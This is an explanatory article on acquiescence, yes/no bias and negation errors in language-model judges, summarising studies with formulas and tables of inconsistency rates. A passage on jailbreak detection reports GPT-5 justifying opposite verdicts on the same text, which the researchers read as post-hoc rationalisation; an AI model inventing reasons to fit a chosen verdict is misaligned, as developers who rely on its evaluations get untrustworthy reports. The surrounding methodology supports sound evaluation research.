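# Question polarity and acquiescence in language-model judges

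## Judges, verdicts and the wording of the question

A language-model judge is a language model that gives a verdict on a piece of text, usually an answer that another model wrote. Developers use judges to evaluate models, filter training data and score answers during training. The verdict is often a single word, such as "yes" in reply to "Is this answer correct?". If the developer instead asked "Is this answer incorrect?", a consistent judge would reply "no". Some judges reply "yes" to both questions, or "no" to both. The quality that the developer records for the answer then depends partly on the wording of the question.

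Question polarity is the choice between asking whether a property holds and asking whether it fails to hold. Acquiescence, a term from survey research, is a tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes. It is easy to confuse with a preference for the word "yes" or with leniency towards the answer being judged.

### From a prompt to a verdict

A request to a judge contains an item, a question and a set of permitted labels. The item is the text to be judged, plus whatever the judge needs to assess it, such as the user's query or a reference answer. The labels vary between projects. *Polistemics* (2026), an evaluation of models as sources of political information, gives the judge a query, an answer and a definition of one dimension of quality, such as impartiality, and permits only "Yes" or "No" to each sub-question. The judge prompt in *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision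 for Self-Evolving Search Agents* (2026) includes a reference answer and five criteria for a match, and permits only "Correct" or "Wrong".

Judges also compare pairs of answers. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) write this as y = J(P), where the prompt P = (I, Q, R₁, R₂) contains an instruction, a user's question and two responses, and y is the response that the judge J picks. A judge of single answers receives only one response, R. Rewording the question put to that judge changes only I, not Q or R, so the verdict should not change.

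There is more than one way to get a label out of a model, as Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, set out. In a generative readout the model writes a reply and a program matches the reply to a label. In a scoring readout the model writes nothing, and the program compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the permitted labels as continuations of the prompt. For a label oᵢ that is |oᵢ| tokens long (tokens are the words or pieces of words that a model processes), the calculation is

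ℓᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) · log P(oᵢ | prompt), pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ).

Suppose "yes" and "no" are each a single token, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10, with the rest spread over other words. The readout then returns 0.75 for "yes" and 0.25 for "no".

Since September 2026 several companies have also released typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer in one pass and never write text. The first was TypeSafe's Jev. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, compared 14 of these models with judges built on Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5. Five were statistically indistinguishable from GPT-5.6 (without reasoning) at picking the better answer. One of Subramanian's set-ups for these newer judges still uses yes/no questions. It asks a checklist of them about each answer, on correctness, completeness and the like, and averages the results.

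Whatever the readout, the verdict depends on what the resulting label means in that question. A "yes" passes the answer if the question is "Is it correct?" and rejects it if the question is "Is it incorrect?" If p is the probability of "yes", the probability of a pass is p under the positive wording and 1 − p under the negative one.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) mostly reverses questions by changing the adjective (correct to incorrect, valid to invalid), because "Is it not correct that...?" can sound like an invitation to say yes. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, similarly objects to "Don't you agree that...?" because it is not always clear whether "yes" means agreement.

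### Two error rates

Measuring a judge requires answers whose correctness is already known. The table shows an invented judge on 100 invented answers, 60 of them correct.

| | Judge passes ("yes" to "correct?", "no" to "incorrect?") | Judge rejects ("no" to "correct?", "yes" to "incorrect?") | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| All answers | 87 | 13 | 100 |

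The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the judge passes, here 57 of 60, or 95%. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, here 10 of 40, or 25%. Both rates count the judge's verdicts rather than the words it uses to give them, so their meaning stays the same when the question's polarity changes.

A single accuracy figure would hide the problem. This judge is right on 67 of the 100 answers, but on a pool with 90 correct answers and 10 wrong ones, the same two rates would give an accuracy of 88%. Accuracy would rise because there were fewer mistakes to catch, even though the judge was no better at catching them. The rates in this example are invented, but *Beyond Consensus* (2025) reports similar ones for models that judged feedback on high-school programs, with a TPR above 96% and a TNR below 25%.

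### Three tilts and one wrong answer

Three hypothetical judges are grading "Sydney", a wrong answer to the question of which city is the capital of Australia. Each would recognise the mistake if it had no bias. The first has a word preference and says "yes" whenever "yes" is an option. The second is acquiescent and agrees with whatever the question proposes. The third is lenient and passes the answer however the question is worded.

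Each judge gets both polarities of the question twice, once with the labels "yes" and "no" and once with letters, where A means "it is" and B means "it is not".

| Imaginary judge | "Is it correct?" (yes/no) | "Is it incorrect?" (yes/no) | "Is it correct?" (A/B) | "Is it incorrect?" (A/B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word preference | yes: pass | yes: reject | B: reject | A: reject |
| Acquiescent | yes: pass | yes: reject | A: pass | A: reject |
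| Lenient | yes: pass | no: pass | A: pass | B: pass |

With yes/no labels, reversing the question changes the verdicts of the word-preferring and acquiescent judges but not that of the lenient judge, which is wrong both times. A developer who tested judges only by reversing questions would therefore miss the leniency, because detecting it requires testing judges on answers known to be wrong.

A judge that favors the word "yes" and a judge that tends to agree can't be told apart by their yes/no answers. More questions of the same form would not help, because saying "yes" to them always means agreeing. Braun tries to separate the two by asking "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", where "no" amounts to accepting the clause. This seems to me only a partial solution, because the question could also be read as proposing the disagreement, in which case "yes" is again the agreeing answer.

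Asking for a letter instead of "yes" or "no" separates the two judges better. The judge that prefers the word "yes" can no longer choose it, so it decides on the merits of the answer and rejects Sydney under both wordings. The acquiescent judge still agrees with whatever the question proposes. Because the choice of letter and the order of the options can also affect the verdict, a careful test lets A stand for "it is" in half the requests and "it is not" in the other half, and prints the options in both orders.

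Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, ran this kind of test on ten frontier models, using moral dilemmas instead of answers to grade. On a scale from −1 to +1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had an apparent yes/no bias of −0.91, of which −0.70 came from a preference for the word "no" and −0.21 from a preference for the option printed last. It had almost no bias towards affirming or denying as such. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had an apparent bias of only −0.08, but neutral labels revealed a bias of +0.42 towards the affirmative verdict. This is the closest thing to acquiescence in Huang's data, and a test using only yes/no labels would have missed it.

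Redefining "yes" and "no" is no substitute for using neutral labels. *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2026) swapped the written definitions of two options and counted how often Jev then chose a different definition. Jev did so on 32.5% of 1,200 questions when the options were "yes" and "no", compared with 2.1% for 0 and 1 and 1.7% for A and B. With "yes" and "no", Jev was often following the ordinary meaning of the word instead of the definition in the prompt. A test that redefines the words would not separate this fault from a bias towards the word "yes".

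A judge can also give the same word to a question and its negation because it ignores the negation. Azizi and colleagues negated yes/no questions for four small open decision models, and the returned probabilities barely moved, so accuracy fell from above chance to below it. Such a judge would say "no" to both questions about Sydney, the wrong answer, and "yes" to both about Canberra, the right one. A judge that prefers the word "yes" would say it to all four. The test set needs both correct and wrong answers to distinguish the two kinds of judge.

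The imaginary judges are extreme cases. In a real judge, the evidence also affects the verdict, so a tilt probably matters most where the evidence is weak. Lukassen and colleagues found this pattern for other biases in typed decision models. Most of their tests mainly changed verdicts that the model had been unsure about.

### Acquiescence in surveys

Survey researchers found the same problem in people long before anyone used a model as a judge. Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, defines acquiescence as the tendency to endorse an assertion in a question regardless of its content, and estimates the average effect at about 10%.

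That figure is based on several kinds of evidence. Across ten studies, an average of 52% of people agreed with an assertion, but only 42% disagreed with its opposite, although the two replies express the same view. Across seven studies, 22% agreed with both a statement and its reversal, and 10% disagreed with both. In eight other studies, 14% more people agreed with an assertion than chose the same view when the question offered two alternatives. Yes/no questions are also affected, as people answer factual questions correctly more often when the right answer is "yes".

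Psychologists have mostly attributed acquiescence to an agreeable personality, while sociologists have mostly attributed it to deference towards interviewers of higher status. Krosnick favours a third account, satisficing, in which people settle for an answer that is good enough. They tend to look first for reasons to agree, and some tire before they look for reasons to disagree. As evidence, Krosnick cites findings that acquiescence is more common when questions are hard and when respondents are tired. These explanations are about people, and there is no particular reason to expect them to hold for a language model, though the methods of measuring acquiescence transfer more easily.

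The usual remedy for acquiescence is to word half the items in reverse. A questionnaire on extraversion might include both "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted", each rated from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). The researcher then flips the reversed item by subtracting its score from 6. Suppose a person's true position is t and acquiescence adds a points to every reply. The ordinary item scores t + a. The reversed item has a raw score of (6 − t) + a, which becomes t − a after the flip. Averaging the two scores gives t, which removes the effect of acquiescence, and subtracting the second from the first gives 2a, which measures it.

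The cancellation is exact only if the tilt is equally strong under both wordings and no reply is limited by the end of the scale. It works equally well for true acquiescence and for a preference for the word "agree", so it corrects the average without identifying the cause.

### The 2023 personality tests

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, applied this method to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all since superseded. They gave each model a standard 50-item personality questionnaire and compared its answers with those of 1,015,342 people who had taken it online. Their measure, agree bias, is the average score on ordinary items minus the average flipped score on reversed items. A program that always chose the strongest agreement would score 5 − 1 = 4.

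The average human agree bias was close to zero. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each had an agree bias of about 1.5 scale points, which is a shift of 0.75 points per item on the simple model above. Both differences from the human distribution were statistically significant. GPT-4's agree bias was 0.6, which was higher than that of 89% of the human respondents, but its difference from the human distribution was not statistically significant.

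In a second experiment, the models filled in another questionnaire while playing various personas. As the persona changes, agreement with ordinary and reversed items on the same trait should move in opposite directions. When they presented each item in a fresh context, Sühr and colleagues found this pattern to a limited extent in GPT-4 and not at all in the other two models.

The paper suggests that the bias could come from training on human feedback, if the people who rate replies prefer models that agree with them, but it does not test this. The models also answered with letters or numbers that stood for points on the scale. If a model favoured a particular letter or number that happened to be at the "agree" end, its score would look the same as acquiescence unless the codes were also reversed. Because a personality test has no answer for the model to pass or reject, the experiment could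 not measure leniency.

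## Asking the same question both ways

Sühr and colleagues reversed the items of a personality test, which has no right or wrong answers. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to judges in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*. They asked 14 language models about 3,300 items, once in each polarity, for a total of 6,600 verdicts per judge.

The judges were four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, o4-mini, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5), six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and four of Meta's LLaMA 3 models. Newer models have since replaced all of them. The items came from four public datasets, including one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model help with something it should refuse.

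| Task | Items | Positive question | Negative question | Effect of "yes" to the positive question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 1,000 | Is the answer truthful? | Is it not truthful? | passes the answer |
| Jailbreak detection | 300 | Did the response give concrete guidance towards the prohibited goal? | Did it avoid such guidance? | condemns the response |
| Toxicity | 1,000 | Is the text toxic? | Is it non-toxic? | condemns the text |
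| Grammar | 1,000 | Is the text grammatically correct? | Is it grammatically incorrect? | passes the text |

The original wording of the truthfulness pair was "is the ANSWER truthful to the QUESTION?" and "is the ANSWER not truthful to the QUESTION?". The rest of the prompt was the same for both. It instructed the judge to think step by step, write a one-sentence rationale and finish with "Yes" or "No", which was the only part of the response that counted.

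### Four cells and two formulas

Each pair of replies falls into one of four cells. In the symbols below, 1 means "yes" and 0 means "no", and the reply to the positive question comes first.

| Positive question | Negative question | Share of pairs | What the replies amount to |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | p₁₀ | the property holds |
| no | yes | p₀₁ | the property does not hold |
| yes | yes | p₁₁ | a contradiction |
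| no | no | p₀₀ | a contradiction |

The inconsistency rate is the share of pairs in the two contradictory cells, p₁₁ + p₀₀. It measures how often the judge contradicts itself but not in which direction.

For the direction, Hwang and colleagues start from the share of "yes" replies across both questions:

A = ½[(p₁₀ + p₁₁) + (p₀₁ + p₁₁)] = ½(p₁₀ + p₀₁) + p₁₁.

The four shares add up to 1, so p₁₀ + p₀₁ = 1 − p₁₁ − p₀₀. Substituting this gives A = ½ + ½(p₁₁ − p₀₀). The acquiescence score is the distance of A from one half:

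acquiescence score = A − ½ = (p₁₁ − p₀₀)/2.

The main advantage of asking both questions is that the score doesn't depend on the base rate, the share of items that have the property. A consistent judge answers "yes" exactly once per pair, so it scores zero whether 5% or 95% of the texts are toxic. Counting "yes" replies to the positive question alone would mix the judge's bias toward one answer with the base rate.

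The difference p₁₁ − p₀₀ equals the share of items that the judge credits with the property under the positive wording, minus the share it credits under the negative wording. If a judge has a score of +2 percentage points on truthfulness, a developer who uses the positive question will report a truthfulness rate 4 percentage points higher than one who uses the negative question.

The inconsistency rate gives a lower bound on the judge's errors, even if nobody knows the right answers. When exactly one of the two questions should be answered "yes", a yes-yes or no-no pair contains exactly one wrong verdict. The average error rate over the two wordings is therefore at least half the inconsistency rate. The inconsistency rate gives no similar upper bound, because a judge that is wrong about an item under both wordings is still consistent. A lenient judge can accept every wrong answer under both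 wordings and still score zero on both measures.

The acquiescence score cannot separate acquiescence from a preference for the word "Yes" or "No", because every prompt used those words as its labels.

### The results for 14 judges

Hwang and colleagues publish the inconsistency rates and the scores but not the cells p₁₁ (yes-yes) and p₀₀ (no-no), which can be calculated from the two formulas. The sum p₁₁ + p₀₀ is the average of a judge's four task rates, weighted by the number of items in each task, and the difference p₁₁ − p₀₀ is twice its score. For GPT-5, the sum is 4.7% and the difference is −2.8 points, which gives about 1.0% yes-yes and 3.7% no-no. For LLaMA 3.3 70B, the sum is 8.4% and the difference is +4.8 points, which gives about 6.6% yes-yes and 1.8% no-no.

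The table applies this calculation to all 14 judges. Its first column is the published average, which weights the four tasks equally, so the last two columns do not add up to it exactly.

| Judge | Inconsistency rate (%) | Acquiescence score (points) | Yes-yes (%) | No-no (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 66.3 | +0.2 | 31.9 | 31.5 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 23.7 | +2.2 | 12.2 | 7.8 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 8.0 | +1.2 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
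| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 7.9 | +2.4 | 6.6 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 47.7 | +0.2 | 23.4 | 23.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 59.5 | −18.2 | 11.2 | 47.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 16.7 | −2.9 | 3.8 | 9.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 26.4 | −3.5 | 11.1 | 18.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 8.2 | +1.3 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7.0 | +2.2 | 5.3 | 0.9 |
| o4-mini | 7.6 | −0.9 | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 7.6 | −0.6 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.7 | −0.8 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
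| GPT-5 | 5.8 | −1.4 | 1.0 | 3.7 |

No judge was fully consistent. GPT-5-mini contradicted itself least often, on 5.69% of pairs, and LLaMA 3.2 1B most often, on 66.29%. Random answers would be contradictory on half of the pairs, so LLaMA 3.2 1B and the 3B Qwen did worse than chance. On grammar, LLaMA 3.2 1B gave the same word for both versions of the question on 92% of pairs.

Its acquiescence score is still close to zero because its yes-yes and no-no pairs are almost equally common. The score should therefore always be reported with the inconsistency rate. An average over tasks can also mislead. Qwen 2.5 14B looks much worse than the 7B model on average, but only because of toxicity, where it gave contradictory answers on 71% of pairs, compared with 6% for the 7B model. The 14B model was more consistent on the other three tasks.

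The larger models' scores are small, but most are not due to chance. GPT-5's cells correspond to about 32 yes-yes and 124 no-no pairs, a split that would be very unlikely if both kinds of pair were equally probable. GPT-4o's split, about 98 to 135, is weaker evidence, at about 2.5 standard errors from even. Hwang and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and these calculations treat the items as independent.

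Hwang and colleagues report that the direction of the bias depends on the model family. All four OpenAI models lean towards "no", a direction that Braun also found in English. All four LLaMA models lean towards "yes", though the smallest barely does, and the Qwen models are mixed. The paper suggests instruction tuning, alignment methods or decoding as possible causes but does not test any of them.

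Among the open models, size may explain the results better than family does. Both Qwen models above 30 billion parameters lean towards "yes", and the 72B version scores nearly the same as LLaMA 3.3 70B. The data cover only three families, and models in one family share much of their training, so it is unclear whether family or size matters more. The answer matters to anyone who hopes that using a panel of judges from different companies will cancel out their individual leanings towards "yes" or "no".

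### Different tasks, different negations

The inconsistency rate also varied by task. Averaged over the 14 judges, it was about 25% for both jailbreak detection and truthfulness, and about 17% for both toxicity and grammar. Small models account for much of this inconsistency. The four OpenAI judges averaged 9.8% for jailbreaks, 7.2% for truthfulness, 6.1% for grammar and 3.6% for toxicity.

Hwang and colleagues measured each task's effect on the judges' answers by subtracting each judge's overall share of "yes" replies from its share on that task, then averaging over judges. On average, judges said "yes" more often than usual on grammar (by 3.3 points) and toxicity (2.7 points), and less often on truthfulness and jailbreak detection (3.0 points each). The paper attributes the differences to the meaning of the tasks and the risks attached to them.

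The form of the negation may also matter, since it varies with the task. The toxicity and grammar tasks put the negation inside the adjective ("non-toxic", "incorrect"), truthfulness uses a separate "not", and jailbreak detection uses the verb "avoid". It is therefore unclear from these data whether truthfulness is harder for judges to assess consistently or "not truthful" is just harder for them to interpret than "untruthful".

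*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* tests 29 models on the same logical question worded with "incorrect" or "invalid" and then with "not correct" or "not valid". Average accuracy was 52.3% with the prefix and 33.6% with the separate "not". Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 78.1% to 20.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 78.5% to 17.5%. The share of "yes" replies rose from 10% to 66% for Opus and from 24% to 85% for Sonnet, as would be expected if they took "Is it not correct that...?" as a request to confirm the statement.

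The effect on Hwang and colleagues' results was probably much smaller. Their judges wrote a rationale first, while most of the 29 models answered directly, and "is the ANSWER not truthful" sounds less like a request for confirmation. A rise in "yes" replies would also not explain why answers shifted towards "no" on the truthfulness task. Still, the cleanest paired questions would use the same form of negation in every task.

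### Repeats and ordinary rewordings

A judge may change its verdict even when the question stays the same, because models produce their output partly at random. Hwang and colleagues checked this by running GPT-5-mini three times on identical prompts. Its verdicts disagreed on 0.8% of items, compared with 5.69% when the question was asked in both polarities. If the 0.8% counts any disagreement among the three runs, the rate for two runs is lower, about 0.5%, because when one run differs from the other two, only two of the three pairs disagree.

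Random variation therefore explains little of GPT-5-mini's inconsistency. But the other 13 judges are noisier, so their repeat baselines need to be measured separately.

The experiment also has no control for ordinary rewording, which might change some of a judge's verdicts even when the polarity stays the same. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measure this in *JudgeSense*, and arrived at their method partly through a mistake about polarity.

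The first version of their benchmark compared a judge's raw answers to different wordings of the same request. Most of the factuality prompts used "YES" for an accurate statement, but one asked whether the response contained factual errors, so "NO" meant it was accurate. A judge that understood both prompts gave different answers, which the benchmark recorded as a disagreement. This inflated the measured disagreement rate for every judge. The rates were also nearly the same across judges, which suggested a fault in the benchmark, because real instability would vary from model to model.

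Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew that version after review. It had other serious faults. Its 75 items were written into the code, although the description said they came from existing benchmarks, and the correct answer came first in every pairwise comparison.

Hwang and colleagues avoid the polarity mistake because they expect a consistent judge to answer the two versions of a question with opposite words. Anyone who computes agreement between prompts automatically could still make it, unless their program converts each word into a pass or a rejection before comparing them.

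The rebuilt JudgeSense has 880 items and 25 judges, and all of its prompts for a task have the same polarity. One factuality pair asks whether a statement is "factually correct" and whether it is "accurate". Each judge also receives identical prompts twice. The cost of rewording is then

ΔJSS = (agreement between two wordings) − (agreement between two identical prompts),

where JSS stands for Judge Sensitivity Score. On factuality the average over 24 judges was −0.057, with a standard error of 0.012 after allowing for similarities between models from one vendor. In other words, a harmless change of wording cost 5.7 percentage points of agreement beyond random variation.

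Both experiments tested LLaMA 3.3 70B on factual statements from TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that invite common misconceptions. In JudgeSense, rewording the prompt lowered agreement between the model's verdicts by 4.8 points, while identical prompts always produced identical verdicts. In Hwang and colleagues' test, reversing the polarity produced contradictions on 15.5% of truthfulness items. The comparison is rough because the items and prompts differ, but it suggests that reversing the question caused about three times as much inconsistency as rewording it.

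GPT-5's results are harder to interpret. Its inconsistency rate on truthfulness was 5.6%, about the same as the average effect of rewording in JudgeSense, which has no OpenAI models. Perhaps most of GPT-5's contradictions on that task have nothing to do with polarity. Its overall tilt is harder to explain by rewording alone. If an ordinary rewording changes verdicts equally often in both directions, it adds as many yes-yes as no-no pairs and does not change the acquiescence score. Only a wording that sets a stricter or looser standard would shift the score.

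The repeat baseline also depends on how a developer runs the judge. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on factuality through a direct connection and then inside an agent harness, a program that runs a model as an agent and in this case sent it the items in batches of fifty. Through the direct connection, agreement was 100% for identical prompts and 95.6% for reworded ones. Inside the harness, the figures were 91.0% and 90.0%. The apparent effect of rewording fell from 4.4 points to 1.0, even though the judge's verdicts had become less stable. Because a noisy judge already gives inconsistent verdicts on identical prompts, subtracting the baseline can make it look robust to rewording. It is safest to report both agreement rates as well as the difference.

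### When the judge ignores the negation

A judge that ignores the negation, as the small decision models did in Azizi and colleagues' tests, also gives contradictory pairs of answers, which can be mistaken for a bias toward one answer.

Suppose a judge says "yes" to the positive question on a share s of the items, and overlooks the negation on a share g of them, chosen at random. Then p₁₁ = gs and p₀₀ = g(1 − s). The inconsistency rate is g, and the acquiescence score is

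g(2s − 1)/2.

If s is one half, the score is zero. But if the judge overlooks the negation on 10% of items and 80% of the items have the property, the score is +3 points, which is larger than that of any OpenAI or LLaMA model in the table. If only 20% have the property, the score is −3 points. An unbalanced dataset can turn a reading error into an apparent tilt whose direction depends on which class is larger.

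This formula implies that s = p₁₁/(p₁₁ + p₀₀), which can be used to test the explanation. If the explanation is right, s must be about 21% for GPT-5 and 79% for LLaMA 3.3 70B. Hwang and colleagues describe their truthfulness and toxicity sets, which contain 2,000 of the 3,300 items, as balanced. An accurate judge would say "yes" to about 1,000 of these items and "no" to about 1,000, so its overall share of "yes" answers would be between about 30% and 70%, whatever it answered on the other two tasks. Both models' values fall outside this range, so ignoring negation at a uniform rate cannot explain either tilt. Ignored negation could still contribute if a judge overlooks it more often in some tasks than in others.

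A more direct test is to compare items that have the property with items that lack it, as in the Canberra and Sydney example, but Hwang and colleagues do not report their results that way.

In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked small open models "Is the proposed answer correct?" and "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" They ranked the proposed answers by how strongly the model favoured the word that meant the answer was correct. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. A fixed preference for one word shifts every answer's score by the same amount, so it doesn't change the ranking or the AUROC. A value well below 0.5 means the model is answering backwards, usually ranking wrong answers above correct ones.

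That happened with Qwen2.5-7B. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, its AUROC fell from 0.757 under the positive question to 0.351 under the negative one. A judge whose scores were unaffected by the negation would get 1 − 0.757 = 0.243. On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, the AUROC fell from 0.838 to 0.432, but on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K it fell only from 0.883 to 0.730. The model apparently missed the negation on MMLU and TriviaQA but mostly handled it on GSM8K.

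Across 13 combinations of model and dataset, the two verdicts were inconsistent on 10% to 78% of items. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest rate, but it contradicted itself on at most 41% of pairs in any of Hwang and colleagues' tasks. One possible reason for the difference is that Jang and colleagues' models had to answer immediately, without writing a rationale, though the items also differed.

Jang and colleagues then looked for the judgment in the model's internal activations. They fitted a linear predictor to these activations to tell correct from wrong answers under the positive question, and its AUROC was 0.815. Under the negative question, the same predictor's AUROC was only 0.650.

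To repair the predictor, they compared the activations for the same item under different instructions. The differences lay mostly along a few directions, typically eight. Removing those directions from the predictor raised its AUROC under the negative question to 0.802, almost as high as before. They found the directions without using correctness labels or the negated correctness question.

They also fitted a predictor to the model's own verdicts on the positive question and removed the same directions from it. When the model's two verdicts conflicted, this predictor, applied to the activations under the negative question, still matched the verdict on the positive question with an AUROC of 0.953. The model seems to have kept its assessment of the answer but chosen the wrong word to express it. This result shows what the activations contain but not which computation causes the failure. The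 main models (versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral) are also old and small.

Newer models still overlook negation in other settings. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked models open questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", which accept any suitable answer except the one to the ordinary question. When the models had answered the ordinary question correctly, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated that answer to the negated question in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. A lean towards "yes" or "no" cannot explain this, because neither word was an option.

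These questions are odd, and a model may assume that the "not" is a slip, so the rates should not be applied to judges. A more informative finding is that models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident of it. In open models, Yoon and colleagues traced this to a signal from the negation that weakens the original answer and strengthens a favourite alternative. The model still gives the original answer if that answer has too much support. If judges work similarly, they could ignore negation in clear cases, whereas a tilt should mainly affect doubtful ones.

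### When two noes are both right

The formulas assume that the correct answer to exactly one of the two questions is "yes". Logicians call statements paired this way contradictories. Contraries cannot both be true, but they can both be false. "This review is positive" and "this review is negative" are contraries because a review can be neutral, and a judge that answers "no" to both questions about a neutral review is correct.

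A judge that correctly answers "no" when asked whether a neutral review is positive, and "no" again when asked whether it is negative, still counts as inconsistent. If 20% of the reviews are neutral, a perfect judge has an inconsistency rate of 20% and an acquiescence score of −10 points. Contraries always lower the score, so a developer who tests a judge with opposites like "positive" and "negative", "safe" and "dangerous" or "helpful" and "harmful" may find a lean towards "no" that does not exist.

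In most of Hwang and colleagues' question pairs, exactly one question should be answered yes. The jailbreak pair may be an exception. A response that vaguely sketches a crime may not provide "actionable, concrete guidance", yet it seems wrong to say that it avoided giving any. GPT-5 contradicted itself on 10.7% of the jailbreak items, about twice its rate on the next worst task.

Two of its published rationales show what happened. In one, the goal was to steal from a charity. Asked if the response provided concrete guidance, GPT-5 said "no", because the text was vague and only mentioned things like setting up a fake charity. Asked if it avoided such guidance, GPT-5 also said "no", because setting up a fake charity and soliciting donations on social media was a specific tactic. In the other, the goal was a video game glorifying violence against civilians. GPT-5 said "yes" to both questions,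 describing the same text first as a set of specific design elements and then as a generic description without concrete steps.

Hwang and colleagues interpret this as rationalisation, in which the model settles on a word and then produces a reason for it. The charity response could also simply be a borderline case that neither description quite fits. That explanation does not work for the video game, because two contrary descriptions cannot both be true. There, the standard for what counts as concrete changed with the question. Two chosen examples do not show how often either explanation applies.

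*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) avoids the problem by design. Each of its 160 items has three possible labels, and the prompt states that exactly one applies. In the inference items, for example, a second sentence may follow from the first (entailment), conflict with it (contradiction) or do neither (neutral). The paper asks "Is it true that the label is entailment?" and "Is it true that the label is not entailment?" These questions are contradictories, whereas "Is it entailment?" and "Is it contradiction?" would be contraries.

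Three labels per item give 480 pairs. Li and colleagues put them to Jev, the typed decision model, and to Qwen3.8-27B, an open model. They read Qwen's answers in two ways, first by taking the probability of "yes" as its next token and then by asking it to write down a probability. A probability above one half counts as a "yes". The last two columns show the results of applying the formulas above to their counts.

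| Judge and readout | Yes-yes pairs | No-no pairs | Inconsistency rate | Acquiescence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 31 | 1 | 6.7% | +3.1 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B, next token | 4 | 196 | 41.7% | −20.0 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B, written probability | 47 | 10 | 11.9% | +3.9 points |

The same Qwen model leans strongly towards "no" with one readout and slightly towards "yes" with the other. So a tilt measured with one readout may not apply to another, even if the model, the items and the questions are the same.

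Overlooking the word "not" cannot explain the 196 no-no pairs. Only one label in three applies, so a judge that overlooked the "not" at random would produce about two no-no pairs for every yes-yes pair, but the actual ratio is 49 to 1. Li and colleagues also asked about the same possibilities without using "not", such as whether the label was "either neutral or contradiction". On average, the next-token readout gave the possibilities even less probability with this wording than with the negated wording. The model was therefore too reluctant to accept that one of the other two labels applied, whether or not the question contained a negation.

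Random variation also explains little of this. The two probabilities in a pair should add up to 1, but Jev's were off by 0.064 on average, while repeated identical requests would produce a gap of only about 0.013. For Qwen's next-token readout, the figures were 0.293 and 0.006.

Jev contradicted itself mostly when it was uncertain. Its pairs missed by 0.142 on average when its answer to the positive question was within 0.2 of one half, and by 0.018 when the answer was at least 0.4 away. Of its 31 yes-yes pairs, 22 came from the uncertain group. Qwen's next-token readout missed by 0.296 when it was uncertain and 0.272 when it was confident. A developer could catch most of Jev's contradictions by reviewing the cases near one half, but would miss many of Qwen's that way.

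## The lean towards answering no

In Li and colleagues' test, the direction of Qwen's lean depended on the readout. Several earlier studies instead describe a general lean towards "no" in language models, which would be the reverse of acquiescence in people. Most of these studies compare a yes/no question with the same question in another format, such as a choice between two named options, so a difference in the answers could come from either format.

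The first direct search for acquiescence in language models found no consistent pattern. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, tested nine models, including Llama 2 and GPT-3, on survey questions and modified versions of them. Only 176 of the questions concerned acquiescence, as Braun points out, and the modified versions used ambiguous phrases like "wouldn't you say".

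### Braun's legal questions

Braun's own study was much larger. It put 7,595 binary questions about legal texts to Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small 24B, Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o. Newer models have since replaced all five. Seven of the nine tasks were in English, one was in German and one in Polish. The models had to reply with one word.

Each question came in five wordings. For the task of spotting definitions, they were:

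- neutral: "What type of sentence is this?", with the options "Definition" and "Other"
- yes/no: "Is the sentence defining a term?"
- agree: "Do you agree that the sentence is defining a term?"
- negated agree: the same with "Don't you agree"
- disagree: the same with "Do you disagree"

In English, the yes/no wording raised the number of answers equivalent to the second option ("Other" in this example) by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. The "agree" wording had a similar effect. For four of the five models, the "disagree" wording produced more "no" answers than the neutral wording produced second-option answers. Since "no" here meant accepting the definition, Braun concluded that the models prefer the word "no" whether it signals agreement or disagreement.

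The last comparison doesn't support that conclusion. Llama 3.1 8B chose the second option 479 times under the neutral wording and said "no" 1,390 times under the "disagree" wording, which Braun reports as a rise of 190%. But answering "no" to "Do you disagree that the sentence is defining a term?" corresponds to the first option, "Definition", which the model chose 2,915 times under the neutral wording. The 1,390 "no" answers are 52% below that count.

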